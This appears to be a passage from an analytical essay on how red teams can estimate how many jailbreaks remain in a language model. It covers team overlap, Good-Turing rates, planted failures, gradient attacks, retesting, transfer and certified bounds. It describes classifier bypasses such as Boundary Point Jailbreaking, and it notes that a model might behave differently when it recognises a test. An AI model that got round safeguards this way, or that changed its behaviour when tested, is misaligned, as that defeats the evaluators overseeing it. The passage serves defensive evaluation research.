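Schneier's point about spies suggests one test. Suppose two teams attack the same model independently. Team A finds 20 jailbreaks, Team B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. If Team B's finds are a random sample of all the jailbreaks, Team A has found about 12/15, or 80%, of the total. The total is then about 20/0.8 = 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two remain. If the lists have only one jailbreak in common, Team A has found about 1/15 of the total, so the total is about 300.

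Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. The general formula is

N = ab/m,

where a and b are the numbers that the two teams found and m is the number they have in common.

A small overlap between the teams' finds gives only a rough estimate of the total number of jailbreaks. With 12 jailbreaks in common, the 95% confidence interval is 23 to 34, but with only one in common, it is about 70 to 12,000. Even if the total were 70, the teams would have missed about half of the jailbreaks.

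The estimate can be much too low if the teams think alike. Suppose a model has 1,000 jailbreaks, but both teams have read the same papers and look only for the same 25. If they find 20 and 15 of those, they will have about 12 in common, and the formula will again give 25. Schneier makes a similar objection to the argument about spies in *Simultaneous Discovery of Vulnerabilities*. He says the argument assumes that people discover flaws at random, though much of the evidence suggests otherwise. The estimate can also be too high if the teams have different specialities. If one attacks only through images and the other only through text, they may find no jailbreaks in common even if each finds almost everything in its own area.

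The most informative teams would use very different methods but have access to the same inputs. Human experts, a gradient search and an attacking language model would be a good combination. If they kept finding the same few jailbreaks, shared habits would be unlikely to explain the overlap.

The teams also need a rule for when two jailbreaks are the same, and a sensible one is to count them as one if a single repair would block both. If the teams compared exact prompts instead, they would find almost no overlap, because a model with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. Broad categories such as role-play would be too coarse, since almost all of the teams' jailbreaks would then overlap.

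Of the tests described earlier, the comparison of random and expert searches by Timm and colleagues is the closest to this one. Both searches succeeded most often in the same domains, but this is weak evidence that they found the same limited set of weaknesses. Both drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither could have found a jailbreak that needed a different one. The comparison also measured success rates by domain, not how many jailbreaks the two searches had in common. Public contests and bounties suit this test better, because many people attack the same model separately and the organisers can see which of them report the same jailbreak.

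### The rate of new finds

A single team can make a similar estimate from its own records. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a team makes n tries and finds some kinds of jailbreak repeatedly and others only once. If f₁ is the number of kinds it has found exactly once, the chance that the next try will reveal a new kind is about

f₁/n.

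This is because a try picked at random from the record has a result not seen in the other tries only if that kind of result appears once, which is true of f₁ of the n tries. The next try should therefore produce a new kind of result with a probability of about f₁/n.

A related formula estimates the total number of kinds. If the team has found S kinds, f₂ of them exactly twice, the total is about S + f₁²/(2f₂). The table applies both formulas to two imaginary teams that have each found 40 kinds of jailbreak in 10,000 tries.

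| | Found once | Found twice | Chance that the next try is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team with few rare finds | 8 | 4 | 0.08% | 48 |
| Team with many rare finds | 30 | 5 | 0.3% | 130 |

Both teams have found the same number, but the second has probably missed far more. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the same statistics to gaps in the coverage of machine-learning systems, describes the formula for the total as a lower bound. Even the low figure of 48 therefore does not rule out many very rare kinds.

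*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to fuzzing. It treats each test input as an animal and the program behaviour it causes as the animal's species. The chance of finding a first flaw can be estimated even when the fuzzer has found none, because the fuzzer still discovers other behaviours, such as new paths through the code. The chance that the next input causes any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a first flaw. Böhme tested the method on six security-critical programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

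In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme argues that this kind of extrapolation requires only repeated samples from the same source. It does not assume smoothness, so it can apply to software even though a program can work on one input and crash on the next. Testing a bridge at a few critical loads, by contrast, works because the bridge's behaviour changes smoothly between them.

Böhme also describes the method's limits. The estimate covers only what the fuzzer can produce, so a phone-app fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find a flaw that depends on one. It also covers only flaws that the detector recognises. A fuzzer that learns from its results changes its own chance of success, which violates the assumption of a constant source. All three problems are worse for jailbreaks, where judges make many mistakes and good attackers learn constantly.

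In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ran this test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, though for ordinary failures instead of jailbreaks. They wanted a developer to be able to check the estimate after every session and stop when it was low enough. With standard statistical methods, stopping this way makes the estimate too optimistic, because the developer may stop during a lucky run.

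Their solution works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before each session that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a limit, such as 5%. In the boldest version, the money grows by 5% after a session with no new kind of failure and shrinks by 95% after a session with one. If the true chance is 5% or more, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 therefore gives 95% confidence that the true chance is below 5%. This takes 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, about the same as the rule of three requires. The real method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting times, so that new failures early in the test do not wipe out the gambler's money.

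About 15% of the coding sessions contained a failure, and a language model sorted these failures into 538 categories. The developer needed an average of 3,045 sessions to be confident that the chance of a new category was below 10%. Failures therefore look plentiful, but the categories were narrow, averaging fewer than two failed sessions each. Broader categories would have made new ones rarer. Using an automated judge with random checks reduced the number of careful labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but increased the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

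Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the harm from a failure too rare to appear in the sample but serious enough to matter. Their guarantee also requires the developer to know how the tested tasks differ from those in real use. That may be possible for programmers' requests, but nobody knows the distribution of prompts future attackers will send.

### Planted failures

An organiser can test how thorough a search is by planting known failures in a copy of the model. They could train the copy to answer harmful requests that are disguised in a particular way, or undo an old fix. A red team then attacks the copy without being told what to look for. If the team finds 16 of 20 planted failures and 8 natural ones (failures the organiser didn't plant), it probably finds about 80% of the failures, which suggests the model has about 10 natural failures. If it finds only 4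 of the 20 and the same 8 natural ones, the estimate is 40.

Planting failures is especially useful when the team finds no natural ones. A team that found 18 of 20 planted failures would miss a similar natural failure about 10% of the time, and would miss three out of three about 0.1% of the time. A team that found only 2 of 20 could miss ten out of ten 35% of the time.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that nobody can judge how much evidence a failed attack provides without this kind of check, which scientists call a positive control. Kaur's version uses a reference model that the tester knows to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur says they almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

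How much a failed attack tells us also depends on how often the same attack would succeed against an acceptably safe model. If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure raises the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would have to produce about 4,400 clean answers to give as much evidence, if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. But if the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success rate does not by itself make an attack's failure informative.

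Kaur warns against counting each prompt in such a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial, because one bad idea at the start can spoil them all. By this standard, the 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Claude Fable 5.1 count as far fewer than 6,500 trials.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-2, and two automated attacks missed most of the known solutions. Anthropic's bounty programme became an accidental test when participants missed a weakness that outside experts found.

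A search that recovers every planted failure may still miss natural ones, because organisers can plant only what they can imagine. Undetectable backdoors are the extreme case of failures a search can miss. The model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case, Kaur notes, the success rate on the reference model would overstate how well the search works on the real target.

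### Attackers with greater access

A developer can compare attacks by ordinary users with attacks by teams that have access to the model's gradients, its internal activations, the filters' scores, or far more computing power. If failures are rare, all of these teams should struggle too. If ordinary users merely lack a good way to search for failures, the better-equipped teams should succeed much more often.

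When Athalye and colleagues attacked defended image classifiers with full access to the networks, most of the defences failed, but the better of the two adversarially trained networks performed as its inventors had claimed. It resisted both the original attacks and the later ones with full access, which is good evidence that it had fewer failures of the specified kind.

For language models, the results mostly suggest that failures exist but haven't been searched for. In the Qwen3 comparison by Ehghaghi and colleagues, extra safety training helped against attacks in ordinary language but not against the gradient-based attack. Testing only the ordinary-language attacks would have suggested that the training had removed many failures. Outsiders can run gradient-based attacks on models with downloadable weights, but they need the developer's cooperation to run them on commercial models.

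An attack with greater access to the model may find failures that an outsider could find only with enormous effort. It can also miss failures, since the attacks on GPT-2 used the model's internal calculations and still did worse than brute force. A tester should therefore first check whether the attack can find failures planted in the model.

In the simulation by Böhme and Falk, each doubling of the number of machines put about 31 more flaws within reach, so multiplying the machines by 100 would add about 200. A red team that used 100 times as much computing power and found nothing new would have strong evidence against a similar long tail of flaws, at least for its own method of attack.

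### Repairing failures and testing again

Geer and Schneier disagreed about what happens after a repair. A developer can measure this directly by fixing each failure a red team finds and recording how much effort the next one takes. Suppose each kind of failure turns up once in 100,000 random tries. If the model has 10 kinds, finding the first takes 10,000 tries on average, and finding the last, after nine repairs, takes 100,000. If it has 1,000 kinds, the first takes 100 tries and the tenth takes about 101. A steep rise in effort suggests that few failures remain, while flat effort suggests that the repairs have hardly reduced their number.

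Schneier's point about uneven distribution complicates this. If some failures are easy to find and many others are hard, searchers will find the easy ones first, and the effort needed to find another will rise even though many remain. A better search method can also reduce that effort while the number of remaining failures shrinks. Both happened with the Firefox browser. Its developers first used Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes. These clearly left many vulnerabilities in place, because Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, according to a Mozilla post that Schneier quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

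Slashdot's *Mozilla Uses Anthropic's Mythos To Fix 271 Bugs In Firefox* reported that Mozilla nevertheless concluded that "the defects are finite" and that people can now find them all. LWN's *Firefox* quotes part of the reasoning, that Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can find and the model cannot. That finding is compatible with a jump from 22 to 271, but it does not establish that the total is small. Searching the repaired browser again with equally capable tools and similar spending would be more informative. If flaws are as scarce as Geer believed, that search should find far fewer than 271.

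Several groups have run versions of this test on language models. Adversarial training repeats the cycle of attack and repair. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, it reduced the number of failures mainly for attacks similar to those used in training.

In a larger example, bounty participants testing Anthropic's classifiers needed more hours to find a universal jailbreak for the single filter than for the older pair of filters, and they found none for the final design. This is consistent with universal jailbreaks becoming scarce. But participants found only five universal jailbreaks in all, and Anthropic changed the whole design as well as fixing particular flaws.

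Retraining may also replace old failures with new ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that a jailbreak can stop working after retraining even if the new model is no more secure. After each repair, the red team should therefore search for new failures as well as retry its old jailbreaks. In one of the study's audits, people confirmed only about 60% of the responses an automated judge had called vulnerable, so judging errors may also look like changes between models.

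### Resistance to new kinds of harm

The repairs that worked best may cover only one subject. To test this, a developer could train the defence on some kinds of harm, such as chemical and biological weapons, and leave out others, such as explosives. The same red team would then try to jailbreak the model on both. The model should resist almost as well on the subjects left out of training if it learned a general tendency to avoid harm, as Pope's view suggests, but much less well if the training only fixed the weaknesses the developer had found.

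Kaur makes a related distinction between a model that refuses particular wordings and one that avoids the underlying harm, and recommends that developers add to their usual results a report on kinds of attack they kept out of training.

Developers rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to run a controlled experiment, but results from released models provide some evidence. UK AISI found a gap between biological and other harms on a single model, and Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. Both results suggest that developers have added defences for particular subjects without removing a more general weakness.

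Some jailbreaks work in several domains. Timm and colleagues found that most universal jailbreaks from their random search worked in only one domain, but many more of the expert's worked in three or more. Some techniques raised success rates in every domain examined on both of the weaker models, while the effect of others depended on the model and the domain. Blocking one of the broad techniques could therefore improve security in several domains at once. It would be a good sign if security improved in domains the developer had not been trying to protect.

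A biology filter may leave few failures in biology and have no effect on hacking, so poor transfer does not show that the defended subject has many failures. This matches Errata Security's compromise, in which failures are sparse in one well-defended subject but plentiful across all subjects. The developer may also have chosen looser rules for the new subjects, because many requests about explosives or hacking have legitimate uses. A fair test would include only requests that the rules clearly forbid.

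### Certified bounds

A certified bound is proved for every input in a specified set, so it does not depend on a search that could miss failures. Böhme draws the same contrast between verification and fuzzing.

For example, suppose that a text filter flags a harmful request when it arrives alone, and an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible additions. The defender can rule them all out by running the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, and so on up to 20 tokens removed, then blocking the prompt if any version is flagged. One of these 21 versions is always the original request, which the filter flags, so no addition of up to 20 tokens can get the request through.

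The guarantee requires more computation when the attacker has more freedom. If the attacker can insert up to five tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the defender has to check about 79 million shortened versions. The proof does not apply if the attacker can reword the request, which most jailbreakers do. The filter would also refuse more innocent prompts, because it would block any prompt that looked harmful with a few words removed.

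Proofs about a network's calculations are limited mainly by the size of the network. One method tracks the range of values that each layer could produce for a given set of inputs. The ranges usually widen from layer to layer, so in a large network the final range is often too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the network's size.

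The value of the proof also depends on how accurately it describes what it should rule out. Nobody has a formal definition of usable help with a weapon, so a proof about a chatbot has to rely on something simpler, such as the decision of a particular filter. If the filter misjudges the original request, the proof guarantees the wrong answer. Conventional software has similar problems. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum. The protocol had a formal proof of cryptographic soundness, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation.

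### Can any finite search be enough?

All these tests are open to the objection that somebody may invent a better attack method, unless a proof covers every relevant input. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that running a fuzzer without finding a flaw, however long it runs, cannot justify any confidence that none exists.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, for example, had withstood nearly all human attacks when the UK AI Security Institute broke them with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which relies only on whether the system blocked each input. The human teams could have found mostly the same failures as each other, and few new ones in their last thousand hours, without any warning that this method would work. Planted failures might not have given a warning either, because the organisers would have had to plant some that only the new method could find.

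The usual reply is that all empirical security depends on such evidence. People trust ciphers because many attacks on them have failed. Kaur compares red-teaming with drug trials, which also cannot prove that a drug is harmless. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept trials but required them to be large enough to support companies' claims.

Kaur's calculations show that lower failure rates take far more prompts to confirm. If a model answers 520 prompts without a failure, the odds that it fails on 0.5% of prompts rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. The same result raises the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate only 1.3-fold. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs a 100-fold change. That takes 915 answers without a failure to distinguish a 1% rate from half that rate, but about 92,000 to distinguish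 a 0.01% rate from half that rate.

These figures apply only to prompts from the tested source. An attacker with a new method draws prompts from a different source, where the failure rate might be far higher. The figures therefore justify confidence against a stated class of attackers, such as people using known methods with a certain budget, but not the claim that few failures exist for any method. That claim becomes more plausible when very different searches all find few failures and each has reliably found failures planted to test it, but a single new method can still overturn it.

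| Test | Result that supports few failures | Result that supports an inadequate search | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between teams | Very different teams find mostly the same jailbreaks | Each team finds mostly new ones | Shared habits increase the overlap; separate specialities reduce it |
| Rate of new finds | Almost every kind has turned up several times | Many kinds have turned up only once | Judging errors, narrow or broad categories, and attackers who adapt |
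| Planted failures | The team recovers nearly all of them and finds few natural ones | The team misses many of them | Natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Greater access | Gradients, activations and extra computing power reveal little more | Better-equipped attackers succeed far more often | The better-equipped attack may itself be weak |
| Repair and retest | The next failure costs much more after each repair, even for new methods | The cost stays flat, or a new method finds many more | Easy failures come first; retraining can create new ones |
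| New kinds of harm | Resistance extends to subjects outside the training | Resistance drops sharply outside the trained subjects | Rules differ between subjects; a narrow filter can still work well on its own subject |
| Certified bounds | A proof covers every input an attacker could realistically use | A missing proof is not evidence either way | The proof may cover too few inputs or define failure badly |
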